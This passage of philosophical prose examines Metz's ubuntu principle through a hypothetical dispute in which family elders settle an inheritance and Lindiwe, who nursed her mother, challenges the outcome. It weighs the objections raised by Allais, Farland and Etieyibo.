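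This suggests a middle position in which the elders use their own judgement and anyone affected may use the principle to challenge the result. Lindiwe could ask whether they would have moved a son out of the house after he had nursed his mother for six years. If they would not, they have to justify the difference or change the settlement. They would still have to decide for themselves how to weigh the nursing against the roof, but they couldn't ignore the nursing. People can use ubuntu in this way even if Allais is right that it is one important value among several.

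The elders could also correct the principle. If families across the country insisted that a home is not something one member can sell, that would be a reason to think Metz's account of relationships leaves something out. Judgements from real disputes would also answer some of Farland's doubts about the intuitions Metz started from.

Metz could still hold that his principle explains what makes a settlement right, but he would have to accept that the elders are often better at finding one.

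The family would also need to agree on who decides whether the elders have answered a challenge. If an outside mediator decides, someone with a written principle can overrule the people who know the practice, which is Etieyibo's worry. If the elders decide, the uncle who discounted Lindiwe's claim will judge her complaint against him. The family might ask a respected woman from another family to hear the complaint, or agree that no settlement stands until Lindiwe accepts the elders' answer. Metz's principle requires the family to take her complaint seriously, but it doesn't determine which of these arrangements to choose.
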